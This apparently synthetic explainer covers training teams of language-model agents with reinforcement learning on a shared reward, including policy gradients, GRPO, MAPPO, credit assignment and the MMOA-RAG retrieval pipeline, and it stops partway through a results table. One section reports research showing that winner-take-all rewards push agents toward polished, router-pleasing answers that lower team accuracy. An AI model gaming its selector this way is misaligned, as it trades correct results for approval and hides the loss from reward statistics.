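# Training teams of language-model agents with reinforcement learning on a shared outcome reward

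## Language-model teams and how reinforcement learning trains them

A language-model team consists of several language models, or several copies of one model, that work on the same task in different roles. Each member is called an agent and has its own prompt and its own view of the task. Agents may share weights and differ only in their prompts, or each may have its own weights. Early teams relied on prompts alone, but researchers have since begun to train whole teams with reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model receives a numerical reward for its outputs and becomes more likely to produce outputs like those that received high rewards. In the simplest arrangement, every agent receives the same shared reward, which is a single score for the team's final result.

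One example is a team of three agents. A planner reads a question and writes a plan. A solver reads the question and the plan and writes an answer. A critic reads the question and the answer, then accepts the answer or objects to it. If the critic objects, the solver revises the answer once. A grading program then compares the final answer with the known one and returns 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. It does not grade the plan or the critic's remarks.

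### One training step

Training starts with rollouts, which are complete runs of the team on a task, recorded for training. Suppose the task is to count the positive whole numbers below 100 that are divisible by 3 or by 5. The planner proposes to count the multiples of 3 (there are 33), add the multiples of 5 (19) and subtract the multiples of 15 (6), which appear in both counts. The right answer is 46, but a solver that skips the subtraction gets 52. Language models sample their words at random, so four rollouts on this task can turn out differently even if the planner writes the same plan each time.

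| Rollout | Solver's first answer | Critic | Final answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46 | accepts | 46 | 1 | +0.58 |
| 2 | 52 | objects | 46 | 1 | +0.58 |
| 3 | 46 | accepts | 46 | 1 | +0.58 |
| 4 | 52 | accepts | 52 | 0 | −1.73 |

The usual rule for turning such rewards into new weights is the policy gradient. A policy is the probability distribution over outputs that a model's weights define. Write $\pi_{\theta_i}(a_i \mid h_i)$ for the probability that agent $i$, with weights $\theta_i$, produces output $a_i$ after reading $h_i$, which is everything in its view so far. The update follows the direction

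$$\nabla_{\theta_i} J = \mathbb{E}\big[(R - b)\,\nabla_{\theta_i} \log \pi_{\theta_i}(a_i \mid h_i)\big],$$

where $J$ is the expected reward, $R$ the reward of the rollout and $b$ a baseline, a reference value such as the average reward. The difference $R - b$ is the advantage. An output with a positive advantage becomes more likely, one with a negative advantage less likely, and the size of the push grows with the advantage. Subtracting a baseline leaves the average direction of the update unchanged, provided that $b$ does not depend on the output in question, and it makes single updates much less erratic. Without it, rewards of 1 and 0 could only push outputs up or leave them alone.

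The formula applies to a team because the probability of a rollout is the product of the probabilities of the agents' outputs. If the critic accepts the first answer, the probability of plan $p$, answer $y$ and verdict $c$ on question $q$ is $\pi_P(p \mid q)\,\pi_S(y \mid q, p)\,\pi_C(c \mid q, y)$. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the planner's weights affect only the planner's term. The training program can therefore update each agent from its own text and the team's reward, and on average the updates still follow the gradient of the team's expected reward. When the agents share weights, the shared model's update is the sum of the contributions from all the roles.

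In the table, the pushes on the four identical plans sum to zero, so the planner learns nothing from this question. The pushes on the solver's correct first drafts total +1.15, and those on its faulty first drafts total −1.15. Individual rollouts can still give the wrong signal. Rollout 2 rewards the solver for a wrong draft because the critic helped turn it into a correct answer, and rollout 4 penalizes the planner for a sound plan. Credit assignment is the problem of working out how much each agent's output contributed to the final reward. A shared reward doesn't separate these contributions within a rollout, so training relies on averaging a noisy signal over many rollouts.

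### Value models and group averages

Methods differ mainly in where the baseline comes from and in how far one update may go. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) takes its baseline from a value model, a second network that learns to predict the reward from the text so far. Researchers often call this network a critic, though it has nothing to do with a critic agent in a team. PPO also limits each update by comparing the new policy with the old one that produced the rollouts. With $\rho_i$ as the ratio of the new probability of an output to its old probability, PPO maximizes

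$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)\big].$$

The clip function limits the ratio to the range from $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.2 and the advantage $A_i$ is positive, the objective stops increasing once the output is 1.2 times as likely as before. Language-model trainers usually apply the formula to each token, the word or word fragment that a model emits in one step.

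A value model is expensive. As the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) notes, it is typically as large as the model in training. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, does without it. The trainer samples a group of $G$ outputs for the same prompt and scores each against the others. In the form that *Multi-hop Reasoning via Early Knowledge Alignment* (2025) gives, output $g$ has the advantage

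$$A^{(g)} = \frac{R^{(g)} - \mathrm{mean}(R^{(1)}, \ldots, R^{(G)})}{\mathrm{std}(R^{(1)}, \ldots, R^{(G)})}.$$

The advantages in the table come from this formula, with a mean reward of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.43. If all four rollouts had succeeded, or all had failed, every numerator would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the question. GRPO keeps PPO's clipping, and its standard version adds a penalty for drifting away from a fixed reference model. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO uses less memory because it keeps two sets of model weights where PPO needs three. It adds that GRPO often runs with far more samples per prompt, since an output's advantage depends entirely on how it compares with the other outputs for that prompt. This comparison causes trouble in teams because the solver's prompt contains the planner's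 plan, which changes from one rollout to the next.

GRPO gives every token of an output the same advantage. Zhang (2026), in the credit-assignment survey *From Reasoning to Agentic*, calls this a crude approximation that still works for shorter runs. The approximation is even cruder for a team, because one advantage covers the text of several agents.

### A cooperative game with partial views

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, write the problem down as a decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP, the standard model of agents who share a goal but not a view. It has seven parts, $\langle I, S, \{O_i\}, \{A_i\}, R, T, H\rangle$. $I$ is the set of agents and $S$ the set of possible states of the task. $O_i$ contains what agent $i$ can observe, which for a language model is a prompt, and $A_i$ contains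 its possible actions, which are whole responses. $R$ is one reward function for the joint action of all the agents. $T$ gives the probabilities of the next state, and $H$ is the limit on turns. A solution is a set of policies $\pi = \{\pi_1, \ldots, \pi_n\}$, one per agent, that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t)\Big],$$

where $\mathbf{a}_t$ collects the actions of all the agents at turn $t$, and each policy may depend only on what its own agent has seen and written. The single $R$ makes the game cooperative. In the three-agent example the state includes the question, the known answer and all the text so far. The planner sees only the question, and the critic sees the answer but not the plan.

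In this version the agents respond at the same time. A chain such as planner, solver and critic also needs an order. *SiriuS* (Zhao, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) provides one by representing the team as a directed graph, in which an arrow from one agent to another means that the second reads what the first wrote.

The views are partial when the team works, but they need not be partial while it trains. The training program holds every transcript and every reward, and it can use them to compute better advantages as long as each finished agent can act on its own prompt alone. The literature calls this arrangement centralized training with decentralized execution. Multi-agent PPO (MAPPO) is its best-known form. Each agent keeps PPO's clipped objective and its own view $h_i$, while one central value model $V$ reads the full state $s$. In the simplest case, with one reward at the end, the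 advantage is

$$A_i = R - V(s).$$

If each agent instead learns with a separate value model based only on that agent's observations, the method is independent PPO. Some papers call both methods multi-agent PPO.

Liu and colleagues compute a central baseline without a value model. Their method, MAGRPO, runs the whole team $G$ times on a task and subtracts the average joint return from each run's joint return. All the agents receive the same advantage for a given rollout. MAGRPO is named after GRPO but does not divide by the standard deviation. It also omits clipping, which is unnecessary because each update uses fresh rollouts from the current policies, and sets the penalty for drifting from the original model to zero so that the agents can move further from it.

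### What carries over from older multi-agent learning

Reinforcement learning for several agents long predates language models, and the field developed around games, robots and traffic control. Zhang's (2026) survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, identifies the ideas that recent work borrows. The central value model comes from MAPPO. The value decomposition methods VDN and QMIX split a predicted team value into one part per agent. VDN adds the parts together, while QMIX combines them under a rule that a rise in any agent's part never lowers the total. COMA uses a counterfactual baseline, comparing the team's return with the return expected if one agent's action were averaged over the alternatives while the other agents' actions stayed the same. These ideas are easier to apply to language models than the original algorithms are. A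 robot in a grid world might have five moves, so COMA can average over all of them. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{500}$ possible replies of 100 tokens, too many for any program to enumerate. Liu and colleagues judge that central value models and decomposition methods also scale poorly to action and observation spaces of this size.

Liu and colleagues treat each complete response as one action, arguing that rewards for single tokens carry little information. Treating each token as an action would keep the set of actions small but make episodes very long. They leave open whether their choice is the best one.

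Rollouts also take a lot of computation. According to *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a solution takes about 500 tokens for a grade-school mathematics problem and 30,000 or more for a hard competition problem. In one software-engineering set-up cited in the survey, a single agent averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task. Language-model teams therefore cannot rely on very large numbers of simulated episodes, as older methods could when each episode took little computation. This is partly offset because the teams are mostly small, with two or three agents in the experiments below, and each agent starts as a competent pretrained model. The Chinese company Moonshot says that its model Kimi K2.5, by contrast, can direct up to 100 sub-agents.

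### From prompted teams to trained ones

The first language-model teams used off-the-shelf models with a prompt for each role. In debate, a popular design, several agents answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own. In *MAPoRL*, Park, Han and colleagues (2025) cite a 2024 paper by Huang and colleagues for the finding that debate does not consistently improve with more turns. They argue that models not trained to cooperate can simulate cooperation without achieving much.

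Later papers that use untrained teams as a baseline support this. In *MALT*, Motwani, Smith and colleagues (2024) tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, alone and as three agents debating for three rounds. Debate raised accuracy from 49.5% to 52% on MATH competition problems and from 84.25% to 86.75% on GSM8K school problems, but lowered it from 74.5% to 71.25% on CommonsenseQA. Zhao and colleagues found larger gains from prompted teams on PubMedQA, which asks questions about medical abstracts. Using a team instead of a single model raised accuracy from 56.4% to 71.8% with GPT-3.5, and from 67.4% to 70.6% with the stronger GPT-4o-mini. How much a prompted team gains evidently depends on the task and the model.

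The next step was to train teams on their own successes. Zhao and colleagues run a team on many problems, keep the transcripts that end in a correct answer, and train each agent on its own part of them by supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate given text. For physics questions, the team is a physicist, a mathematician and a summarizer. When an attempt fails, an additional agent with access to the correct answer writes feedback, the original agent tries again, and a rewording step turns the new attempt into a direct solution with no trace of the feedback. With GPT-4o-mini, training raised the prompted team's accuracy from 42.06% to 46.73% on college physics and from 49.23% to 60% on college chemistry.

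On PubMedQA, Zhao and colleagues also took a trained team of a context analyst and a solver and replaced one agent at a time with its untrained original. Accuracy fell by 0.6 to 2.2 points in all four cases. They interpret this as a benefit of optimizing the agents together, but the test set has 500 questions, so the drops amount to 3 to 11 answers, which is weak evidence. A single GPT-3.5 model trained for both roles scored 70.4%, below the prompted team that had no training.

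Motwani and colleagues addressed the credit problem more directly with a team similar to the running example, made up of a generator, a verifier and a refiner. During data collection, one base model plays all three roles. It writes three drafts for each question, three critiques of each draft and three refined answers for each critique, which makes 27 final answers per question. A refined answer has a value of 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. A critique's value is the average of its three refined answers' values, and a draft's value is the average of its three critiques' values. For example, a draft that leads to six correct answers out of nine has a value of 0.67. Outputs with values above 0.5 count as good and the rest as bad.

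Each role then trains separately. All three models learn to imitate their own good outputs. The verifier and refiner then train with direct preference optimization, which raises the probability of a good output relative to a bad one for the same input. This makes use of the bad examples, which plain filtering wastes. Of the four rollouts above, filtering would keep all of rollout 2, including the solver's faulty first draft, and discard rollout 4, the only one in which both the solver and the critic failed.

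The trained team reached 57.25% on MATH, 81.5% on CommonsenseQA and 90.5% on GSM8K. Motwani and colleagues report these as relative gains of 15.66%, 9.4% and 7.42% over the single model, but the trained team takes a majority vote over three runs, while the single model answers once. Against an untrained team with the same vote, the gains are 3.75, 2.5 and 3.5 percentage points, with standard deviations of about 1.5 to 4 points over four runs. Without voting, the trained Llama team was half a point better than the untrained one on MATH, level on CommonsenseQA and slightly worse on GSM8K. A smaller base model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, improved clearly without voting, from 60.5% to 71% on GSM8K.

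*Multiagent Finetuning* (Subramaniam, Du and colleagues, 2025) removed the need for known answers by treating the majority answer in a debate as correct. Its generators and critics start from the same model, and each is fine-tuned on its own contributions to the debates. Training each agent on different data keeps their reasoning varied. The team kept improving over more rounds of fine-tuning than a single model trained on its own outputs. However, the majority can be wrong, in which case the agents learn the error.

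### Joint training and its near relatives

All three predecessors train every agent in the team, but by imitation or preference learning on stored transcripts. MALT separates the training data from the trained team the most. Its data come from the untrained base model, so the trained verifier first receives a trained generator's drafts when the finished team is used. Joint reinforcement learning removes this separation by having the current versions of the agents produce rollouts together. The reward is used to update two or more agents in the same training run, and the updated team produces the next rollouts. Work of this kind grew quickly. Zhang's timeline of selected papers on trained teams begins in the last quarter of 2024, and nearly all of its entries fall within eighteen months.

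Park and colleagues describe their MAPoRL as among the first attempts to train a whole team by reinforcement learning. They argue for this approach using a stylized game in which each player can act alone for a safe immediate reward or contribute to a joint effort that yields a larger reward, but only once enough contributions have accumulated. A player trained against a fixed partner that cooperated 50, 60 or 70% of the time tended to avoid cooperation. When the researchers computed an equilibrium in which both players adapt to each other, cooperation was much more frequent. They chose the game's rewards themselves, so the game illustrates how training a single agent could fail but doesn't show that language models fail that way.

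Adapting together also has a drawback. Each agent's environment includes its team-mates, so it changes with every update. Liu and colleagues raise this objection to methods in which each agent learns independently from its own reward, since such learners are not guaranteed to converge.

MAPoRL and MAGRPO both count as joint training, but only MAGRPO uses a shared reward in the strict sense. In MAPoRL, a trained verifier model scores each agent's answer, and an agent's reward combines its own score with the scores of later answers it may have influenced. Joint training can also use a single set of weights. MATPO, which Zhang's survey includes, trains one model in two roles, and it counts as joint training because each role is an agent and the update uses text from both.

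A system that trains one agent among fixed partners falls outside the term, no matter how many agents it has. Kimi K2.5 is the prominent example, because the public account describes reinforcement learning for the orchestrator, the agent that creates sub-agents and assigns them tasks. Two widely used coding products, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, also run several agents in parallel. As of May 2026, Zhang found no public statement on whether reinforcement learning was used to train their agents to coordinate, so these products are not evidence for or against joint training.

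## What happens when every agent receives the same reward

With a shared reward, the planner and the solver receive the same number even if only one of them influenced the result. Each agent's update is still correct on average, but it is noisy because it also reflects what the other agents happened to do.

### Why the average update is correct

Let $\tau$ be a complete rollout and $P(\tau)$ its probability. The team's expected reward is $J = \sum_\tau P(\tau)R(\tau)$. Agent $i$'s weights change the probabilities of the rollouts but not the grade that a finished rollout receives. Since $\nabla P = P\,\nabla \log P$,

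$$\nabla_{\theta_i} J = \sum_\tau R(\tau)\,\nabla_{\theta_i} P(\tau) = \mathbb{E}\Big[R \sum_j \nabla_{\theta_i} \log \pi_{\theta_j}(a_j \mid h_j)\Big] = \mathbb{E}\big[R\,\nabla_{\theta_i} \log \pi_{\theta_i}(a_i \mid h_i)\big].$$

As in the example with three agents, the logarithm splits into one term per agent, and only agent $i$'s own term depends on $\theta_i$. The gradient of that term is called the score of agent $i$'s output. $R$ does not have to measure the agent's own work. If an agent's choice makes no difference to the result, the average reward is the same after each of its possible outputs, and the updates to $\theta_i$ cancel out on average.

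Peshkin, Kim and colleagues proved an equivalent result in *Learning to Cooperate via Policy Search*, well before language-model teams existed. They compared a central learner that adjusts every agent's policy with separate learners that each adjust one policy without observing the others' choices. If all the agents receive the same payoff and learn at the same time, both methods produce identical weight updates.

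A correct gradient does not guarantee a good team. Peshkin and colleagues discuss a game in which the first agent chooses between a safe branch that pays 5 and a risky branch. On the risky branch, each agent picks one of two actions, and the team gets 10 if they match and −10 if they don't. If the second agent picks each action between 25% and 75% of the time, the first agent can expect at most 5 from the risky branch, so it has no reason to leave the safe one. As long as it stays there, the second agent's actions don't affect the payoff, so the second agent's gradient is zero and training stops at 5, although 10 is possible. Similarly, a planner could settle on cautious plans because the solver handles ambitious ones badly, and the solver would then never practise the ambitious ones.

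### The other agents' luck

An example with two agents, a planner and a solver, shows where the noise comes from. The planner writes a good plan half the time. The solver finds the right answer with probability 0.8 after a good plan and 0.2 after a bad one, so the team succeeds in half of its rollouts. With a baseline of 0.5 for the question, both agents receive an advantage of +0.5 after every success and −0.5 after every failure.

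The solver's average advantage is $0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times (-0.5) = +0.3$ after a good plan and −0.3 after a bad one. These averages differ because of the plan, not because of anything the solver did. Training therefore tends to raise the probability of the solver's outputs after a good plan and lower it after a bad one, in addition to any change due to the quality of the outputs themselves.

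A baseline that depends on the plan removes this part. It equals 0.8 after a good plan and 0.2 after a bad one, so the solver's average advantage is 0 in both cases. The difference between the two baselines is the planner's share of the result.

| Plan | Answer | Probability | Advantage with baseline 0.5 | Due to the plan | Due to the answer, given the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | right | 0.4 | +0.5 | +0.3 | +0.2 |
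| good | wrong | 0.1 | −0.5 | +0.3 | −0.8 |
| bad | right | 0.1 | +0.5 | −0.3 | +0.8 |
| bad | wrong | 0.4 | −0.5 | −0.3 | −0.2 |

The mean squared advantage is 0.25 with the fixed baseline and $0.8 \times 0.2^2 + 0.2 \times 0.8^2 = 0.16$ with the plan-dependent baseline. The difference, 0.09, is the square of the 0.3 gap between the two baselines.

The solver's expected gradient is the same in both cases. Once the plan is on the page, the baseline $b$ is a fixed number, and

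$$\mathbb{E}\big[b\,\nabla \log \pi(a \mid h)\big] = b\sum_a \nabla \pi(a \mid h) = b\,\nabla 1 = 0,$$

because the probabilities of all possible answers always add up to 1. Suppose, for example, that the solver has a single weight, and that raising it shifts probability from the wrong answer to the right one along a logistic curve. After a good plan, the score is +0.2 for the right answer and −0.8 for the wrong one. With a baseline of 0.5, the average update is $0.8 \times 0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times (-0.5) \times (-0.8) = 0.16$. With a baseline of 0.8, it is $0.8 \times 0.2 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times (-0.8) \times (-0.8)$, which is also 0.16.

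The one-weight solver also shows that a smaller mean squared advantage doesn't always make the updates steadier. An update is the advantage multiplied by the score, and both are now large for the rare wrong answer, so the mean squared update rises from 0.04 to about 0.083. If right and wrong answers had scores of about the same size, the mean squared update would fall too. Ben-Gal and Tong (2026), in *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs*, prove more generally that the expected reward is the best baseline only if the squared size of the score is uncorrelated with the reward.

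A baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged if its expected value, given what the agent has read, does not depend on the agent's own output. The solver's baseline can therefore depend on the plan, which the solver reads before writing anything. The planner's baseline cannot depend on the solver's answer, because that answer depends on the plan. For example, a baseline that equals 1 for every right answer and 0 for every wrong one would cancel the reward, and the planner would learn nothing.

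The planner therefore cannot remove the solver's random variation with a baseline that depends on the answer. That variation accounts for 0.16 of the planner's mean squared advantage of 0.25. Averaging the rewards of four independent answers to the same plan reduces the 0.16 to 0.04. The search tree in MALT averages over later agents in this way, but it requires many more generations.

The noise in each agent's gradient grows with the size of the team. *Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (Kuba, Wen and colleagues, 2021) shows that a team's joint advantage is always a sum of parts like those in the table, each measuring one agent's action given the actions already counted. The variances of the parts also add up, here 0.09 and 0.16. The paper then compares two gradient estimates for one agent. The first uses the value of the team's joint action, and the second uses the value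 of the agent's own action averaged over what its team-mates might do. The extra variance of the first estimate grows linearly with the number of agents and quadratically with the size of their individual advantages. The proof assumes exact value functions, and the experiments used simulated robots and StarCraft II rather than language models, but the source of the noise is the same. A larger team needs correspondingly more rollouts to get equally precise gradients.

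Long runs may have a similar problem. Zhang argues informally that a single final reward provides less information about any one decision as the number of decisions grows, but does not prove this or say how quickly the information declines.

### Why a record of rewards cannot show who contributed

Whether enough data would show which agent matters depends on what the data contain. Ben-Gal and Tong's Proposition 1 uses two small systems. In each, two agents independently output 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the reward equals the output that the system delivers. The first system always delivers agent 1's output, and the second always delivers agent 2's.

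Both systems produce a reward of 1 half the time and 0 half the time, so we can't tell them apart from a log of rewards, however long it is. But agent 1 fully determines the reward in the first system and has no effect on it in the second. If contribution means how far an agent's actual output moves the expected reward, agent 1 contributes +0.5 or −0.5 in the first system and always 0 in the second. No formula that uses only the distribution of rewards can produce both results.

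A log that pairs each reward with the agents' outputs distinguishes the two cases. In the first system, agent 1's output always matches the reward, and in the second the two are unrelated. Shared-reward training relies on this pairing, because each update multiplies the reward by the score (the gradient of the log-probability) of the agent's output. With a baseline of 0.5, agent 1 receives advantages of +0.5 and −0.5 in both systems. In the second system, these advantages are unrelated to its output, so its updates average to zero, but each one still changes its weights. Training therefore needs enough rollouts for these changes to cancel.

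### Why paying only the selected agent is biased

Many teams have a router, a component that picks which of several agents' answers to deliver. Ben-Gal and Tong show that rewarding only the agent that wrote the delivered answer, a rule they call winner-take-all, generally follows the wrong gradient. The rule is an obvious way to cut the noise because only the delivered answer receives a grade.

In their example, two agents answer a question, and the router delivers agent 1's answer with probability 0.8 and agent 2's with probability 0.2. The table gives the expected rewards for three combinations of answers. Agent 1's contribution is the team's expected reward minus the expected reward without agent 1, when the router always delivers agent 2's answer.

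| Agent 1's answer | Agent 2's answer | Shared reward | Agent 1's reward under winner-take-all | Agent 1's contribution | Reward taken from agent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| right | wrong | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| wrong | right | 0.2 | 0 | −0.8 | 0.8 |

In every row, agent 1's reward under winner-take-all is its contribution plus the reward it takes from agent 2. When both answers are right, the team would succeed without agent 1, but agent 1 still receives 0.8 on average.

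Theorem 1 states the same relation for gradients. Let $U_i$ be the reward that agent $i$ can expect from being selected. The router always selects exactly one agent, so the team's expected reward $J$ is the sum of all the $U_j$. Winner-take-all follows the gradient of $U_i$ exactly, and its bias is therefore

$$\nabla_{\theta_i} U_i - \nabla_{\theta_i} J = -\nabla_{\theta_i} \sum_{j \neq i} U_j.$$

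An agent gains by raising its own expected reward even if the others lose more than it gains.

The 0.8 in the table would cause no bias if the router chose at random without reading the answers. Agent 1's output would then not affect how much agent 2 loses, and a constant loss has zero gradient. The bias arises when what an agent writes can change the router's choice.

Suppose that agent 2 is always right and that agent 1 can write in two styles. Agent 1's plain answers are right 90% of the time, and the router selects them half the time. Its polished answers are right 70% of the time, but the router selects them 80% of the time, whether or not they are right. Under winner-take-all, agent 1's expected reward is $0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.45$ with plain answers and $0.8 \times 0.7 = 0.56$ with polished ones, so training pushes it toward polished answers. The team's expected reward then falls from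 0.95 to 0.76. A shared reward would push agent 1 toward plain answers, because its own expected reward would be 0.95 with plain answers and 0.76 with polished ones.

Ben-Gal and Tong also consider this a safety problem, because agents learn to seek selection and this may not show up in the reward statistics. The theorem is exact, but it doesn't give the size of the bias in practice. When they measured the bias in language-model agents, they could not distinguish it statistically from zero. They also study contribution signals, which keep the correct gradient of the shared reward and are meant to reduce its noise.

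### Conditions that common training recipes break

The proof that training on a shared reward follows the team's gradient assumes a plain policy gradient, with rollouts from the current policies, no clipping, and no division by the standard deviation of the rewards. Most training programs break at least one of these conditions.

Generating rollouts takes a lot of compute, so trainers often take several update steps on the same batch. After the first step, the policies differ from the ones that produced the rollouts. PPO and GRPO correct for this with the ratio of an output's new probability to its old one. In the multi-agent version of PPO that Kuba and colleagues describe, each agent's term contains only that agent's own ratio. An exact correction for the whole team would multiply all the agents' ratios. If three agents have each made their outputs 1.2 times as likely, the whole rollout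 is about 1.7 times as likely. Because each agent's term leaves out the other agents' ratios, the agent is partly adapting to its team-mates as they were before the last few steps.

Clipping also shifts the average gradient away from the correct one, because outputs whose ratios have passed the limit stop contributing. If a trainer takes only one step per batch of fresh rollouts, as Ben-Gal and Tong do, every ratio is exactly 1 and clipping has no effect.

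Even fresh rollouts can violate the condition slightly. The score must be computed from the distribution that produced the text, including settings such as top-p sampling, which excludes the least likely words at each step. Ben-Gal and Tong generated text in one pass and recomputed its probabilities in another. Small rounding differences between the passes changed the set of permitted words for 0.4 to 2.5% of tokens, depending on the agent, in the first set of rollouts they checked.

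Subtracting the group average, on the other hand, is harmless. It seems to break the rule about baselines because the average includes the reward of the output in question. For a group of $G$ rollouts, though,

$$R^{(g)} - \mathrm{mean}(R^{(1)}, \ldots, R^{(G)}) = \frac{G-1}{G}\big(R^{(g)} - \text{mean of the other } G-1 \text{ rewards}\big).$$

With four rollouts, using the mean of all four rewards as the baseline gives an update in the same direction as using the mean of the other three, but three quarters as large.

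GRPO's division by the standard deviation does change the objective. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, analyse it for rewards of 0 and 1. Let $u$ be the probability of success on a question. The plain policy gradient raises the average of $u$ over all questions. In the idealized case of very large groups, GRPO instead raises the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{u}$, whose gradient is

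$$\frac{\nabla u}{\sqrt{u(1-u)}}.$$

The denominator is 0.5 for a question with a 50% success rate and about 0.1 for one with a rate of 1% or 99%, so GRPO gives very hard and very easy questions about five times the weight of those in the middle. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) derives the same objective and explains that this happens because the division makes the mean squared advantage 1 for every question, however much the rewards varied before. The division also rescales any penalty for drifting from a reference model if the trainer subtracts it from the reward beforehand, but not if the trainer adds it afterwards.

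For a single question, GRPO's update still points in the direction that raises the success rate. The same holds for a team if the group consists of complete team rollouts on that question. Every agent's gradient is then divided by the same number, so the division changes the relative weight of questions but not of agents. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any such rescaling to the plain success rate. They add that its practical effect on a mixed set of questions is hard to predict, and that a model flexible enough to solve every question would have the same optimum either way.

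| Recipe | Fresh rollouts for every step | No clipping | No division by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGRPO | yes | yes | yes |
| PPO and MAPPO with several steps per batch | first step only | no | yes |
| Standard GRPO with several steps per batch | first step only | no | no |

The last row follows the standard GRPO objective as given in *Prioritizing the Best* (2026). Zhang reports that GRPO is the default in most of the multi-agent papers he surveyed, so for most published teams, the exact result describes a simpler update than the one used to train them.

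The division may matter more when the outcome depends partly on chance. In experiments with synthetic data, *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) trained models to predict the probabilities of random events. Standard GRPO made them extremely overconfident. Predictions were well calibrated with PPO, GRPO without the division, and RLOO, which uses the average reward of the other samples as its baseline. These were single models on a prediction task, so the result is only indirect evidence about teams. But an agent in a team also faces chance, because the same plan can succeed or fail depending on what the solver writes.

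## Training a retrieval pipeline on the quality of its final answer

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) supplies a language model with documents from an outside collection, so that its answers don't depend only on what it memorized in training. In a typical system, one component turns the question into search queries, a search engine finds documents, another component picks the useful ones, and a last one writes the answer. Developers usually train these components separately, even though a document that looks relevant doesn't always improve the answer. *Improving Retrieval-Augmented Generation through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) introduces MMOA-RAG, a method that treats the components as a team and trains them with a shared reward based on the quality of the final answer.

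### Three modules and one score

Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters, serves as the query rewriter, the selector and the generator. The retriever between the rewriter and the selector stays fixed. One test question asks what the Vermont Catamounts soccer team's conference was called from 1988 to 1996. The trained rewriter splits it into two sub-questions, one about the team's current conference and one about the conference's name in those years. The retriever returns five Wikipedia passages for each, since the selector always receives ten in total. The selector picks only Document 5, a passage on the America East Conference, and the generator correctly answers "North Atlantic Conference".

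| Module | What it reads | What it may write | Penalty added to the shared reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query rewriter | the question | any text | −0.5 for more than four sub-questions |
| Selector | the question and ten documents | document numbers, the word "Document" and commas | −1 for repeated numbers or a wrong format |
| Generator | the question and the selected documents | any text | −0.5 for an overlong answer |

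The shared reward is the F1 score of the final answer, which measures how far its words overlap with those of the known answer. Precision is the share of the given answer's words that occur in the known one, and recall is the share of the known answer's words that occur in the given one. F1 is their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

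If the scoring program ignores articles, as such programs usually do, "North Atlantic Conference" scores 1. Before reinforcement learning, the same pipeline answered "Yankee Conference". One of the two words in that answer matches, so precision is 1/2, recall is 1/3 and F1 is 0.4. A wrong answer can therefore give all three modules a sizeable reward.

The penalties are local rewards because each depends on one module's output. They are zero for most outputs, so the three modules usually receive the same reward.

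### The warm start and the update

Training begins with supervised fine-tuning, which teaches the model the three output formats and narrows the range of behaviour that reinforcement learning has to explore. The rewriter imitates public query-rewriting data, and the generator imitates the known answers. For the selector, Chen, Yan and colleagues tried labels from stronger models such as GPT-4o, but the results were disappointing. They settled on a simple rule that marks a document as useful if it shares any word, other than very common ones, with the question or the answer. Nearly every passage about Vermont passes that test for the Catamounts question, and the selector picked eight of the ten documents after fine-tuning.

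All three roles share one set of weights, which saves memory and computation. Chen, Yan and colleagues concede that sharing can make training unstable as the number of agents grows, but they saw no instability with three.

The reinforcement-learning stage uses MAPPO. Each module $i$ receives its reward at the end of its own output:

$$R_i = F_1 + P_i - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_i \mid h_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(a_i \mid h_i)}.$$

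$P_i$ is the module's penalty, and the last term discourages drift from the warm-start model $\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}$. With a value model $V$, the advantage of the token at step $t$ is

$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l \delta_{t+l}, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

where $r_t$ is zero until the last token. If $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ were both 1, the intermediate predictions would cancel and leave $R_i - V(s_t)$. MMOA-RAG sets $\gamma$ to 1 and $\lambda$ to 0.95, so a change in the prediction shortly after a token counts for more than a later one.

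All three roles share one value model. As the equations are written, it takes as input the state of one module at a time, not the joint state of the team, so the method is closer to PPO with shared weights than to MAPPO with a central value model. The value model can still remove some noise because it can predict a low reward when the generator's prompt contains poor documents.

The retriever, Contriever, represents texts as vectors and returns the passages closest to the query. Chen, Yan and colleagues treat it as part of the environment and leave its optimization to later work because it is hard to model as a reinforcement-learning agent. A fixed retriever always returns the same list for the same query, so it has no output probabilities for a policy gradient to adjust. *Towards AI Search Paradigm* (2025), which adopts MMOA-RAG for a larger search system, also treats the web search tool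 as part of the environment.

### What reinforcement learning added

HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA contain multi-hop questions, which require facts from more than one document. AmbigQA contains single-hop questions, many of them ambiguous. All the F1 scores below are out of 100 and come from Llama-3-8B-Instruct with Contriever.

| System | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | AmbigQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple RAG, untrained | 30.67 | 22.84 | 33.56 |
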